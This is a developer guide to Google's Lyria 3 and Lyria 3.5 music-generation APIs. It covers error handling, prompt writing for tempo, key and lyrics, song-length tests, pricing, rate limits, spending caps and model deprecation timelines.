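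Blocked requests are harder to recognise with generateContent. According to Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini models, a blocked prompt produces a response with a `promptFeedback` field and no `candidates`. If Google blocks the output, the response includes `candidates` but no `content` inside it, and `finishReason` gives the reason. If Lyria follows the same pattern, a program that reads the first candidate's content without checking that it exists will crash in both cases.

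For a `RECITATION` block, Google generally advises making the prompt more distinctive and raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied. Only the first suggestion is much use for Lyria, because the Lyria guide doesn't describe a temperature setting.

A program should also handle responses that contain text but no music. The sample at the start of this section checks for audio with `if song.output_audio:`, but a real app should also record the response and tell the user that the song failed, so they don't look for a file that doesn't exist.

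A valid request can still fail. In late May 2026, Dominik Mauritz and another developer reported on Google's developer forum that every request to Clip and Pro was failing (*Since two days Lyria returns 500 INTERNAL*, 2026). The second developer resent an identical request that had worked the day before, and it failed all five times. The same key still worked with a Gemini text model. Pro took 26 to 41 seconds to fail, while a badly formed request failed instantly, which suggests that the fault occurred during generation.

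The failures came around the time Google made `steps` the default, but the schema change is an unlikely cause because both developers were using generateContent. Mauritz got the same error when he tried the Interactions API. He eventually moved to Vertex AI, where his requests worked. A Google employee replied that the company could not reproduce the problem, and the thread ends without an explanation.

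For temporary errors, Google recommends waiting about one second before the first retry and doubling the wait each time, with a small random variation so that many programs don't all retry at once. Its Python library does this automatically, for up to four retries. With Pro, however, if all five attempts take 30 seconds to fail, the call lasts almost three minutes, including the waits. In response to the May failures, the second developer made fewer attempts and cut the time limit for each from 75 seconds to 30. That limits the delay, but 30 seconds is probably too short for Pro and could cut off songs that would have succeeded.

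Retrying does not help with permission errors. M_U reported in *Paid Tier 2 project gets Lyria 3 Pro HTTP 403 across multiple API keys* that Pro returned the same 403 error for three keys, even though billing was active and the project was below its published limits. All three keys belonged to one project, so the restriction may have applied to the project or account. Google staff asked for the project number in a private message, and the public thread does not give the cause.

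## Controlling the music through the prompt

Developers control almost everything about a Lyria 3 song by describing it in words. A request to Clip or Pro has no separate setting for length, tempo, key or things to leave out. Users report that the model follows instructions about genre, mood and tempo well, but instructions about musical key poorly. In tests of Lyria 3.5, most songs were close to the requested length, but one ran ten seconds over.

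### Seeds and negative prompts

Lyria 2 accepts a seed and a negative prompt (a list of things to leave out). For Lyria 3, Google Cloud's *Generate music with Lyria* shows only text and images as input. Google Cloud's *Lyria music generation prompt guide* describes a `negative_prompt` parameter alongside Lyria 3's features without naming the models that accept it, but Google Cloud's API reference documents the parameter only for Lyria 2.

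Companies that resell access to Pro disagree about whether it accepts a seed or a negative prompt. Replicate's *google/lyria-3-pro* lists a seed but warns that it may not reproduce a song exactly. WaveSpeedAI's *Google Lyria 3 Pro Music* recommends both a seed and a negative prompt. Scenario's *Google Lyria* and Pika both say that Pro has neither.

The first two companies don't explain what happens to the extra fields. A reseller could turn a negative prompt into ordinary text, such as "no drums", before sending the request to Google. A seed is harder to imitate, so these companies may be passing it to a setting that Google has not documented for Lyria, or it may do nothing. A developer can test whether the seed has any effect by sending the same prompt and seed several times and comparing the songs.

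On Google's own platforms, developers have to put exclusions in the main prompt. For a track without singing, Google's guide uses the phrase "Instrumental only, no vocals." The same approach works for instruments, although nobody has published figures on how often it succeeds. "Solo piano" is probably safer than "piano, no drums", because it describes the sound the developer wants.

### Genre, instruments, mood and voice

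*Ultimate prompting guide for Lyria 3 models* (Nguyen and Chinoy, 2026) recommends covering genre, mood, instruments, tempo, vocal style and lyrics, in that order. If the prompt names no instruments, the model chooses them to suit the genre. A request for a jazz ballad might produce piano and upright bass, so a developer who wants a vibraphone should ask for one.

Lyria 3 is very good at following the general genre, mood, energy, main instruments, singer's gender and subject of the lyrics, according to *5 prompt tips for Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro* from Artlist, a company that offers the model to video makers. It is worse at detailed vocal textures, very specific instruments and production effects such as tape hiss. If a prompt names several genres, the model usually picks one.

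Some of this contradicts Google's advice. Nguyen and Chinoy suggest asking for a "gravelly" voice, which is one of Artlist's examples of what doesn't work, and their main sample prompt combines bossa nova with R&B. Neither company gives measurements. Artlist benefits when customers use Lyria, so its criticisms are more convincing than its praise, and Google had good reason to choose examples that worked. Scenario also warns that complex mixtures of genres can make a song less coherent. A developer who wants a mixture should probably name one main genre and describe what to borrow from the other, such as "bossa nova with a hip-hop drum beat".

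### Tempo

Developers can specify the tempo in words or in beats per minute (BPM). At launch, Google promised control of tempo "with high accuracy", but its only examples were "fast" and "slow". Artlist reports that the model follows specific BPM values very well, and Scenario finds them more reliable than words.

The automated test by Adorni and colleagues offers some support. Lyria 3's descriptor score, 0.868 out of 1, was the highest in the test, and half of that score measures tempo, mostly as the difference in BPM. The researchers don't report tempo separately, but even if Lyria 3's timbre had been perfect, its average tempo score must have been at least

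$$\frac{0.868 - 0.5}{0.5} = 0.736$$

This suggests that the model follows tempo fairly well, but a request for 96 BPM may not produce exactly 96. An app that needs an exact tempo can measure the result with beat-detection software and stretch the recording slightly.

A separate tempo setting would not necessarily work better. Lyria RealTime has one, but a developer reported on Google's forum that switching between 60 and 200 BPM made no audible difference (*BPM parameter in musicGenerationConfig has no effect on tempo (lyria-realtime-exp)*).

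### Key and beat

Developers can specify a key, such as G major, according to Google's guide. Artlist includes key among the instructions the model does not interpret well, and no published test has measured how often Lyria 3 gets the key right.

Other music models also struggle with key. In *Beyond Prompted Agreement*, Wang (2026) generated the same pieces with no key in the prompt, with one key, and with a different key. ACE-Step 1.5 and Stable Audio 3 each produced the requested key about 67% of the time, compared with 6% or less when the prompt didn't mention that key. A third model, LeVo2, produced the requested key only 5.5% of the time. These figures are approximate because, when a clear majority of experts agreed on a key, the key-detection software matched them only about 80% of the time.

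Key matters most when someone will sing or play along, or when an app joins two tracks. An audio editor can shift a finished song by a semitone or two without much damage, but changing it from minor to major is much harder.

Wang also found that specifying a time signature can backfire. Stable Audio 3 produced music with four beats to the bar 97% of the time with no instruction about the beat, but only 56% of the time when the prompt included "4/4 time signature". Lyria 3 may behave differently, but developers have little reason to request 4/4 because most pop songs use it anyway.

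### Lyrics and language

Developers who want their own words sung should put them after the label "Lyrics:" and keep musical directions out of that part, because the model may sing those too. Scenario puts words for backing singers in parentheses.

Nguyen and Chinoy list eight supported languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese. The lyrics normally follow the language of the prompt, but a developer doesn't have to translate the whole prompt. *Guide to Prompting for Music*, from the image and music service getimg.ai, recommends keeping the musical instructions in English and pasting in lyrics in the other language. One song can also mix languages, as in Google's example of a duet between a man singing in English and a woman singing in French.

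There is little evidence on how closely the model's vocals follow supplied lyrics. Scenario automatically transcribed one Portuguese song from Lyria 3.5, but confirmed only that the opening line was correct. An app that shows lyrics on screen should transcribe the song and compare the transcript with the supplied lyrics.

### Images

According to Scenario, a picture of a rainy city at night might lead to dark ambient sounds, while one of a festival might bring in percussion and brass. Scenario advises using similar images, or else stating which part of the song each belongs to. It made one Lyria 3.5 track from pictures of a greenhouse on Mars, a neon alley and an alpine cabin, giving each its own time range, tempo and key.

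Scenario finds that a detailed text prompt influences the music more than a single image does, so important requirements, such as the tempo or the absence of vocals, are better stated in the text. According to Nguyen and Chinoy, developers can also attach PDFs on Vertex AI, but the Gemini API guide mentions only images.

### Section tags and timestamps

Section tags such as `[Verse]` and `[Chorus]` set the order of a song's parts but leave their lengths to the model. Timestamps also specify when each part should start and end. Google Cloud recommends giving each part its own description and an intensity out of ten, and allows a different key or tempo for each.

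Both are mainly useful with Pro. Artlist reports that the model often moves a timestamp to the nearest bar (a short group of beats). This usually makes the music sound more natural, but it can put it out of sync with a video.

### A prompt for a 60-second song

The maker of the holiday video app could send this prompt to Pro or Lyria 3.5:

```text
Create a 60-second acoustic pop song at 120 BPM in G major.
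The mood is carefree and warm. Ukulele, upright bass, hand claps
and light drums. A female singer with a relaxed style.
```

[0:00 - 0:10] Intro: ukulele alone, no singing. Intensity: 2/10
[0:10 - 0:30] Verse: singing, bass and light drums. Intensity: 4/10
[0:30 - 0:50] Chorus: full band with hand claps. Intensity: 8/10
[0:50 - 1:00] Outro: ukulele alone, final held chord. Intensity: 2/10

Lyrics:
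[Verse]
We left the city with the windows down,
Sand in our shoes before we reached the shore.
You lost your hat and chased it all around.
We laughed so hard we had to laugh some more.

[Chorus]
Stay a little longer (a little longer),
The tide can wait for you and me,
Stay a little longer (a little longer),
There's salt and summer in the sea.
```

To avoid shifted timestamps, the developer should check that each section contains a whole number of bars. In 4/4, a bar has four beats, so its length in seconds is

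$$\text{bar length} = \frac{4 \times 60}{\text{BPM}} = \frac{240}{\text{BPM}}$$

At 120 BPM, a bar lasts 2 seconds and the 10-second intro is exactly 5 bars. At 85 BPM, a bar lasts about 2.8 seconds and the intro is about 3.5 bars, so the verse would have to start in the middle of a bar. Starting it at the next bar would delay it from 10 seconds to 11.3.

| Section | Length | Bars at 120 BPM | Bars at 96 BPM | Bars at 85 BPM |
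|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intro | 10 s | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Verse | 20 s | 10 | 8 | 7.1 |
| Chorus | 20 s | 10 | 8 | 7.1 |
| Outro | 10 s | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |

A tempo of 96 BPM is probably best here. Pop songs usually group bars in fours, and the verse's four lines would fill eight bars at two bars each. At 120 BPM, the same lines would leave two extra bars that the model would have to fill.

The developer can also work out the tempo from the video. If the chorus should begin at 24 seconds, when the family runs into the sea, and ten bars come before it, the tempo needs to be 240 × 10 / 24 = 100 BPM. At 80 BPM, each of the five 12-second sections in Google Cloud's 60-second example lasts exactly four bars.

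### How close songs come to the requested length

Scenario and Sonilo have published the lengths of songs they made with Lyria 3.5. Scenario tested the model on its own platform, while Sonilo used the Gemini app for its *Lyria 3.5 Review for Video Soundtracks (2026)*.

| Tester | Requested length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1:30 | 1:30 |
| Scenario | About 2:00, several songs | 2:00 to 2:03 |
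| Scenario | Exactly 2:00, with timed events | 2:06 |
| Scenario | About 2:30 | 2:29 |
| Scenario | About 3:30 | 3:00 |
| Sonilo | 1:00 | 59.6 seconds of music in a 61.9-second file |
| Sonilo | 0:54 | 64.0 seconds of music in a 66.0-second file |

Most of the songs were within a few seconds of the requested length. The 3:30 request was bound to fall short because it exceeded the model's limit of about three minutes. Sonilo's 54-second result is more worrying because the request was ordinary. Sonilo had shortened its video by six seconds, moved the timestamps to match, and received a song longer than the first. The loudest part came after the 54-second mark, so trimming the song to fit the video would have removed its climax.

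Sonilo sells a competing product and tried only one musical idea. Its measurements show that Lyria 3.5's timing was unreliable, but the volume of the first song rose through the three sections as requested, from an average of −24.6 decibels to −12.9.

There are no comparable figures for Pro. Google promised better control of length in Lyria 3.5, so Pro may be less accurate. With either model, an app should measure the length of the music as well as the length of the file, because a file can end with a few seconds of silence.

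### Changing a song that is nearly right

Each request is independent, so adding "quieter bass" to the prompt will produce a new song, perhaps with a different melody, instead of an edited version of the old one. According to Google's current guide, this is also true of Lyria 3.5.

The simplest workaround is to generate several versions and choose the best. If one song in three is good enough, the chance of getting at least one good song from five attempts is

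$$1 - \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%$$

Lyria 2 can return several versions from one request, but Lyria 3 has no documented setting for this, so a developer who wants five versions must send five requests and pay for each song. A program can then discard songs with the wrong length or tempo, and a person can choose from the rest.

Google advises trying the prompt on Clip first, which saves time but tests only part of the prompt. For the beach song, the developer could send Clip just the intro and verse, which together last 30 seconds, to check whether the singer and instruments sound right. This would reveal little about the ending, because Artlist finds that 30-second tracks often start and stop abruptly.

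Variation between calls also makes it hard to tell whether a change to the prompt helped. If a developer replaces "warm" with "nostalgic" and the next song is better, the improvement may be due to chance. Comparing several songs from each version of the prompt gives a more reliable answer.

Some changes, such as trimming a long ending or adding a fade, are easier to make in an audio editor than through the prompt. Google returns a single mixed recording without separate instrument tracks, but other software can split it up. Adorni and colleagues used HTDemucs to remove vocals from their test songs, and a developer could use it to isolate the bass and turn it down. It's also worth saving every song you like, since you may never get the same one again.

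## Prices, speed and rate limits

Google charges $0.04 for each clip from Lyria 3 Clip and $0.08 for each song from Lyria 3 Pro, so it costs little to generate several versions and keep the best. Google's limits on requests and monthly spending will probably constrain large jobs more than the price.

### What a song costs

Google listed these prices for the Gemini API on 26 March 2026, the day after launch, and had not changed them by mid-August. Google Cloud listed the same prices for Vertex AI on 29 November. Lyria 3.5 also costs $0.08 per song in the Gemini API, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation.

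The price of a Pro song does not depend on its length, and Google lists no extra charge for the prompt or images, so a request with ten photos costs the same as one with a single line of text.

The Gemini API's free tier does not include the Lyria 3 models or Lyria 3.5. AI Studio's music page also requires a paid key, and Google charges for whatever a developer generates with one, so Google's description of AI Studio as free to use in its price list is misleading for music.

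The table below shows what each model costs for a given amount of music. Lyria 2, the older instrumental model, costs $0.06 per clip on Vertex AI.

| Model | Length | Price | Cost per second | Cost per hour of music | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyria 2 | 30 s | $0.06 | $0.0020 | $7.20 | $600 |
| Clip | 30 s | $0.04 | $0.0013 | $4.80 | $400 |
| Pro, one-minute song | 60 s | $0.08 | $0.0013 | $4.80 | $800 |
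| Pro, three-minute song | 180 s | $0.08 | $0.0004 | $1.60 | $800 |

Clip and Pro cost the same per second when the Pro song lasts one minute. Clip saves money only when 30 seconds of music is enough or the app can loop a single clip. Without looping, a 45-second video would need two clips, which together cost as much as a Pro song and probably wouldn't fit together, because each request produces a different piece.

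Clip costs a third less than Lyria 2 and can also generate vocals. For a business that only needs instrumental loops, the lower price may be the best reason to switch, unless the business relies on Lyria 2's seed to reproduce a track.

Music is also cheap compared with generated video. On Google Cloud's price list, 30 seconds of silent 720p video from Veo 3.1 Lite, one of Google's cheaper video models, costs $0.90, and a Lyria 3 clip to accompany it adds $0.04.

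### Failed and blocked requests

Google's *Billing* guide says the company does not charge for requests that fail with a 400 or 500 error. The guide describes this rule in terms of tokens, but it presumably applies to songs too. One developer testing other Google models complained on the company's forum about being charged for failed calls (*Why do I keep getting 503 errors?*), so developers may want to check their bills after an outage.

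It is less clear whether Google charges for songs that its safety filters block. A blocked generateContent request may not count as an error, so the rule about errors may not cover it. Google Cloud's general rule is to charge only for the input when it filters a response. Lyria has no separate input price, so a blocked song should be free under that rule, but the rule does not mention Lyria. A developer whose users often trigger the filters can compare the number of songs received with the number billed.

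### Does drafting with Clip save money?

Drafting on Clip first, as Google advises, does not always save money. A clip costs half as much as a Pro song, so drafting is cheaper only if it avoids more than one unsuccessful Pro song for every two clips. For example, five clips and one Pro song cost $0.28, while three attempts with Pro cost $0.24.

Suppose a Pro song is good enough with probability $p$, and the developer keeps trying until she gets one. After $n$ drafts on Clip, the average cost is

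$$0.04n + \frac{0.08}{p}$$

If she makes no drafts and one Pro song in three is good enough, a good song costs $0.24 on average. If drafting improves the prompt so that one in two is good enough, the Pro songs cost $0.16 on average. Drafting then costs more than going straight to Pro only if she makes more than two clips.

Improving a prompt is more worthwhile when an app uses it many times. If the holiday video app needs 10,000 good songs from one template, the same improvement saves 8 cents per song, or $800 in total, while even a hundred drafts would cost $4.

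For a single song, the developer's time is worth far more than a few cents. Listening to five clips and one three-minute song takes five and a half minutes, and listening to three full songs takes nine, though she can stop a bad song early. For a one-off song, it is reasonable to make one or two clips, then move to Pro.

### How fast are the two models?

Gupta and Miyara give no generation times to support Google's claim that Clip is faster. The third-party estimates of about 30 seconds for Clip and a minute for Pro are only a rough guide.

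If those estimates are right, Clip takes 30 seconds to make 30 seconds of music, while Pro takes a minute to make three minutes. Pro therefore generates music three times as fast, although each result takes twice as long to arrive.

Drafting on Clip may not save time either. Five clips and one song would take three and a half minutes if the developer requested them one after another, compared with three minutes for three Pro songs. If she sent the five clip requests at the same time and then requested the song, she would wait a minute and a half, compared with one minute for three simultaneous Pro requests.

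The main reasons to use Clip at high volume are therefore its lower price per request and smaller files. At the same bit rate, a 30-second MP3 is one-sixth the size of a three-minute one. Google has not published anything showing that developers can request more clips than songs per minute.

### How Google limits requests

Google usually limits use of the Gemini API by requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day. Music prompts are short, so the two limits on requests matter most for Lyria. Exceeding any limit produces a 429 error. The daily count resets at midnight Pacific time.

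Google counts requests for each project, not each API key, so creating a second key in the same project does not raise the limits. Failed requests count towards the limits even when they cost nothing. With the Python library's automatic retries, a single song could use up five requests during an outage.

Google does not publish the request limits for Clip and Pro. They depend on usage tier and account, and developers have to look up their own in AI Studio. When a developer asked for the daily limits of each paid tier, he was told to check his own project (Pasaribu, in *Clarification on Gemini API Requests Per Day (RPD) Limits*). Google warns that preview models have stricter limits than stable ones and does not guarantee the capacity it lists.

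Google publishes a maximum monthly spend for each tier. Some accounts, depending on their billing history, also have a spending limit for any ten-minute period. Google added the ten-minute limit to its documentation on 23 June, according to Tech Dev Notes.

| Tier | How to qualify | Monthly cap | What the cap buys | Ten-minute limit | What the limit buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Link a billing account | $250 | 6,250 clips or 3,125 Pro songs | $10 | 250 clips or 125 songs |
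| 2 | Pay $100 and wait 3 days from the first payment | $2,000 | 50,000 clips or 25,000 songs | $200 | 5,000 clips or 2,500 songs |
| 3 | Pay $1,000 and wait 30 days from the first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | At least 500,000 clips or 250,000 songs | $200 | 5,000 clips or 2,500 songs |

These numbers are upper bounds for an account that spends nothing on other models, and the limits on requests may be much lower. A new customer can't make 10,000 clips in her first few days, because the $400 cost exceeds the Tier 1 cap. Google upgrades accounts automatically once they qualify, usually within ten minutes.

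### An example: 1,000 clips overnight

Suppose a Tier 1 developer wants 1,000 clips for a library of background music, at a cost of $40. Without a Batch API, her program has to send every request itself. AI Studio shows her a limit of 10 requests per minute and 500 per day. (These two numbers are invented for the example.)

The number of clips she can make per minute is the smallest of three quantities:

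$$\min\left(R,\; \frac{S}{10 \times 0.04},\; \frac{60k}{t}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the limit on requests per minute, $S$ is the ten-minute spending limit in dollars, $k$ is the number of requests her program keeps running at once, and $t$ is the time each clip takes in seconds.

If the program sends one request at a time and each clip takes 30 seconds, it makes two clips per minute, so 1,000 clips would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. With five requests running at once, it makes ten clips per minute, the most her request limit allows. The $10 spending limit would allow 25 per minute, so it has no effect here.

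At ten clips per minute, the whole job would take 100 minutes, but the daily limit stops it after 500 clips. If she starts at 11 p.m. Pacific time, the program makes the first 500 clips by 11:50 p.m., waits for the daily count to reset at midnight, and finishes at 12:50 a.m.

This schedule assumes that every request succeeds. If 10% fail, two days' quota produces only 900 clips, and she has to wait until the following midnight for the last 100.

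The program also needs to handle different 429 errors differently. If it has sent too many requests in the last minute, waiting a minute is enough. Waiting up to ten minutes should fix a spending-rate error. Neither wait helps once the daily quota has run out.

### When every request fails with a quota error

Some developers get a quota error on their first request. In *Requesting allowlist access for lyria-3-pro-preview and lyria-3-clip-preview*, a developer who made background music for YouTube reported that every Lyria request returned a 429 error, and assumed that Google had to approve access to the models.

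Billing is a more likely explanation. The project was using Google Cloud free-trial credit, and according to Google's billing guide, the $300 free trial has not covered the Gemini API since March 2026. The guide also places free-trial accounts in the free tier, which has no access to Lyria. Moving to a paid tier would probably have solved the problem, although nobody from Google confirmed this in the thread.

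### Spending caps and prepaid credit

Nine days before the Lyria launch, Stephen and Babar's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (2026) announced the monthly caps for each tier, as well as caps that developers can set themselves for each project. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* describes a developer with good reason to want a project cap, who found more than $1,000 in charges for generated images after using the API only to translate text.

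A project cap is useful because the tier cap applies to the whole billing account. If a bug makes a music app request songs in an endless loop, the app could use up the month's allowance, and Google would suspend all the other projects on the account until the next month. A $50 cap on the music project could keep a customer service chatbot on the same account running.

Project caps take effect after about ten minutes, and the developer pays for anything generated in the meantime. For an account with the ten-minute spending limit, the overrun should be no more than about $10 at Tier 1 but could reach $200 at the higher tiers.

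Since 23 March, Google has also required some new customers to pay in advance. The minimum purchase is $10, which buys 250 clips or 125 Pro songs. Unused credit expires after a year, and Google refunds it only if the customer switches to paying monthly. When the balance reaches zero, every API key on the account stops working, so an app with paying customers should use Google's automatic top-up. The credit doesn't cover Lyria on Vertex AI, which Google bills separately.

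### Resellers and rivals

Developers can sometimes pay less by buying from a reseller. Pika charges $0.032 per clip and lists Pro at $0.064 per song. Both prices are 20% below Google's, so 10,000 Pro songs would cost $640 instead of $800. Pika also promises to charge only for successful requests. WaveSpeedAI matches Google's prices for both Clip and Pro.

A $160 saving on 10,000 songs is small for most businesses. A developer who makes only a few hundred songs has little reason to use a reseller except for its features or simpler billing. Using one also adds another company whose service can fail.

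The cost per song kept is more useful than the price per song generated for comparing Lyria with other companies' music models. A developer who keeps one in three Pro songs, at $0.08 each, pays $0.24 per song kept. If she kept two in three from a rival model that charged $0.12 per song, she would pay $0.18. She can estimate how many she would keep by running the same twenty prompts through both models and counting the songs she would use.

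### Why some price lists show Lyria as free

Several websites that track AI model prices list Lyria 3 as free. LLM Reference's *Lyria 3 Clip* ranks OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API, as the cheapest provider of Clip, at no cost. LosClouds, another tracker, lists Pro at OpenRouter's price of $0.00 per million tokens, but the description beside it gives the correct price of $0.08 per song.

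The mistake arises because most of these sites were designed for language models, which are priced by the token. LLM Reference, for example, estimates the monthly cost of a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens. Google charges nothing per token for Lyria, so the site's estimate is zero, however many songs the developer makes.

The same mistake can affect a company's own accounts. If its software calculates spending from token counts alone, it will record $0 for 10,000 Pro songs that cost $800. LiteLLM's *Gemini — Lyria (music generation)* explains how LiteLLM, a tool for using and tracking many AI models, avoids this. It stores the price of a song in a field meant for the price of an image, because both are flat charges per item. A developer who uses other tracking software can generate one song and check that the software records a cost of 4 or 8 cents.

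## AI Studio, Vertex AI and the life of a preview model

Google charges the same for a Lyria 3 song in AI Studio, the Gemini API and Vertex AI, so the choice depends on the developer's other needs. AI Studio is for trying prompts by hand. Vertex AI suits companies that already run their software on Google Cloud. As of early December 2026, Google had announced no shutdown date for Clip or Pro on either platform, although it recommended Lyria 3.5 instead of Pro in its Gemini API guides.

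### Trying music in AI Studio

AI Studio's music workspace has two modes. In Text mode, the developer describes the whole song in one prompt, as in an API request. In Composer mode, she builds it section by section, for example a quiet ukulele intro, a verse, then a louder chorus. The API has no separate field for sections, so Composer mode probably turns them into a text prompt with section tags or timestamps.

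Developers need a paid key to test the music models in AI Studio, although some reports promised free testing there. Google made it cheaper to start on 3 September, when it halved the minimum purchase for developers who pay in advance from $10 to $5, which buys 125 clips or 62 full songs.

Developers who only want to hear Lyria 3.5 can use the Gemini app, where Google made it free to all users on 4 September (PPC Land, 2026). The app is a poor place to test API prompts, though, because its templates and its genre and vocal options may change what the model receives.

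AI Studio remains useful after testing because developers have been able to read logs of supported Interactions API calls there since 6 July. API keys created in March may eventually need replacing. On 28 May, AI Studio began issuing a new type, called auth keys, and Google warned that the API would reject the older standard keys from September. Tech Dev Notes recorded on 26 September that Google had removed the warning, so old keys probably still work, but a developer who is updating an app anyway is better off creating an auth key.

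### What Vertex AI adds

On Vertex AI, every request belongs to a Google Cloud project. A program usually identifies itself with a service account, an account for software rather than a person. A company can give this account permission to use Google's models without sharing any employee's login. Charges for Lyria appear on the same bill as the company's other Google Cloud services.

On 22 April, four weeks after the Lyria release, Vertex AI became part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Vertex AI Studio, where customers try models by hand, became Agent Studio, and Media Studio became Agent Media Studio. Instructions from before the change therefore use the old menu names.

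Any Google Cloud customer could use Clip and Pro from launch, but Google had to approve each customer for the first Lyria model on Vertex AI. Barkley (2025) announced that model as a "preview with allowlist" in *Vertex AI is now the only platform with generative media models*.

Some developers assumed that this was still the rule. In *Requesting allowlist access for lyria-3-pro-preview on Vertex AI*, a developer building an ambient music tool for commercial clients asked Google for access to Pro. The reply suggested AI Studio or Media Studio, but the developer needed to call the model from a program with a service account. The program was sending requests to a `:predict` endpoint, which Lyria 2 uses, so the problem may have been the request format rather than a lack of permission.

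Vertex AI also gives customers more say over their data. According to Google Cloud, each request can specify a location, which controls where Google stores data at rest. A company that has promised to keep customers' data in Europe should check which locations Lyria supports before building on it.

The preview terms also allow customers to process personal data under the Cloud Data Processing Addendum, Google's contract on how it handles such data. For example, a greeting card company could include a customer's name and a family story in the prompt for a birthday song. The company may also sell the song, but that permission does not itself provide legal protection if someone sues over it.

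Several of the platform's newer tools do not cover Lyria. On 30 October, Google added a log of details such as delays and error codes for every request, but only for Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. On 11 November, it added labels that let an app identify which user sent a request, so that one person's abuse is less likely to get the whole project blocked. Those labels work with Gemini and Veo, Google's video model. A company making music with Lyria has to keep its own records for both purposes.

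Vertex AI can also serve as a backup. It has its own quotas and doesn't always fail at the same time as the Gemini API. During the failures of late May, one developer got his music app working again by moving to Vertex AI. A business that wants this backup should set it up in advance, because the login and web addresses are different.

### Lyria 3.5 arrives

According to Google, Lyria 3.5 became available in the Gemini API on 3 September, five weeks after its release in Flow Music and the day before the public announcement.

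Tech Dev Notes recorded that Google at first listed two new models, `lyria-3.5-clip-preview` for 30-second clips and `lyria-3.5-pro-preview` for full songs. They cost the same as the March models, Lyria 3 Clip and Pro, and Google's deprecations page listed them as the replacements.

About sixteen hours later, on the morning of 4 September, Tech Dev Notes recorded that Google had removed both pages and added a single model, `lyria-3.5`, for full songs. For short clips, Google's guide again recommended Lyria 3 Clip, which had been a previous-generation model the evening before. Google has not explained the change. Anyone who copied one of the first two IDs on the evening of 3 September should replace it.

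Google's changelog now describes Lyria 3.5 as generally available from 3 September, but the model launched as a preview. Google labelled it "Preview" on the model page that month, and PPC Land found "public preview" in the changelog at the time. According to Tech Dev Notes, Google changed the changelog entry to "generally available" on 15 September, about twelve days after launch, and marked the model as stable in its documentation the next day.

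Developers who had already adopted it didn't have to do anything, because the ID stayed the same. In other cases, they often have to switch to a new ID. For example, when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite left preview in May, Google dropped "-preview" from its ID and shut down the old ID eighteen days later.

### How much warning Google gives

Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a "deprecation" as the announcement that Google will stop supporting a model, and a "shutdown" as the point at which the model stops working. The time between the two is short for a preview model. Vu_Thanh_Tung asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, and was told to expect at least two weeks.

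Google's record in 2026 mostly fits that answer. Gemini 3 Pro's eleven days were an exception, and most other previews got between two weeks and a month. The table below shows four previews that Google withdrew from both platforms.

| Preview model | Deprecation announced in the Gemini API | Shutdown in the Gemini API | Notice | Retirement reported on Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (September 2025 version) | 10 March | 31 March | 21 days | 9 July |
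| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 May | 25 May | 18 days | 9 July |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 28 May | 25 June | 28 days | 17 July |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 28 May | 25 June | 28 days | 17 July |

All four lasted between three weeks and three months longer on Vertex AI. Stable models can also have different retirement dates on the two platforms. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer found that Google listed a 20 October retirement date for that model on Vertex AI but none in the Gemini API.

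On Vertex AI, a request to a retired model typically returns a 404 error, according to Google Cloud, whereas in the Gemini API, Google has recently preferred to redirect requests to a newer model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that on 6 November Google deprecated the preview of Gemini Embedding 2 and redirected requests to the stable version the same day.

If Google did this with Pro, an app would keep producing songs, but they would come from Lyria 3.5. The price would be the same, so the developer wouldn't see the change on the bill and might first learn of it when a customer said the music sounded different.

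Stable models can be short-lived too. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August and by 8 October, eight weeks later, was redirecting its requests to a successor. Lyria 3 Pro, a preview model, has lasted more than eight months.

### Where the March models stand

| Platform | Model | Status | Shutdown date | Sensible choice now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Clip | Preview, recommended for short clips | None announced | Keep using it |
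| Gemini API | Pro | Preview, replaced by Lyria 3.5 in Google's guides | None announced | Move to Lyria 3.5 |
| Vertex AI | Clip | Preview | None announced | Keep using it |
| Vertex AI | Pro | Preview | None announced | Keep using it and watch for a successor |

Google's changelog for the Gemini API contained no shutdown notice for either model up to 3 December. Google Cloud's Vertex AI model page, updated on 24 November, still lists both as previews with no retirement date.

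Pro is more likely than Clip to be removed from the Gemini API soon. The Lyria prompt guide that Google added on 17 September covered Lyria 3.5, Clip and Lyria RealTime, but not Pro. Google also has a stable model that can replace Pro, so it has little reason to make a stable version of Pro.

Lyria 3 Pro has no shutdown date, but Google could set one at any time and leave developers only a few weeks to move their apps. The previews of Google's Veo 3.1 video models had no date either until the end of September, when Google set their shutdown for 22 October, about three weeks later.

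Clip is safer for now, since Google has no newer model for short clips. But Google offers no stable alternative at the same price. A developer who can't rely on a preview could use Lyria 3.5 to generate a 30-second song, which would cost $0.08 instead of $0.04 and might not last exactly 30 seconds.

Google Cloud's release notes through 23 November do not mention Lyria 3.5, so Pro appears to be the newest full-song model on Vertex AI. Customers there who want Lyria 3.5 would have to use the Gemini API, with an API key, separate billing and different data terms. Listeners have shown no clear preference for Lyria 3.5 over Pro, so most businesses have little reason to switch yet.

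### Moving from Pro to Lyria 3.5

In the Gemini API, the only necessary change is the model ID:

```python
# Before
song = gemini.interactions.create(model="lyria-3-pro-preview", input=prompt)

# After
song = gemini.interactions.create(model="lyria-3.5", input=prompt)
```

The new model has the same input limit and the same missing features as Pro. A program written in March that uses the Interactions API may also need an update to read the music from `steps` instead of `outputs`.

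Some of Google's wording still reflects the old line-up. In the Japanese version of its music guide, Google tells developers to use `lyria-3.5` for full songs, then calls it "the Pro model" in the next sentence. The ID in the code is the one to use.

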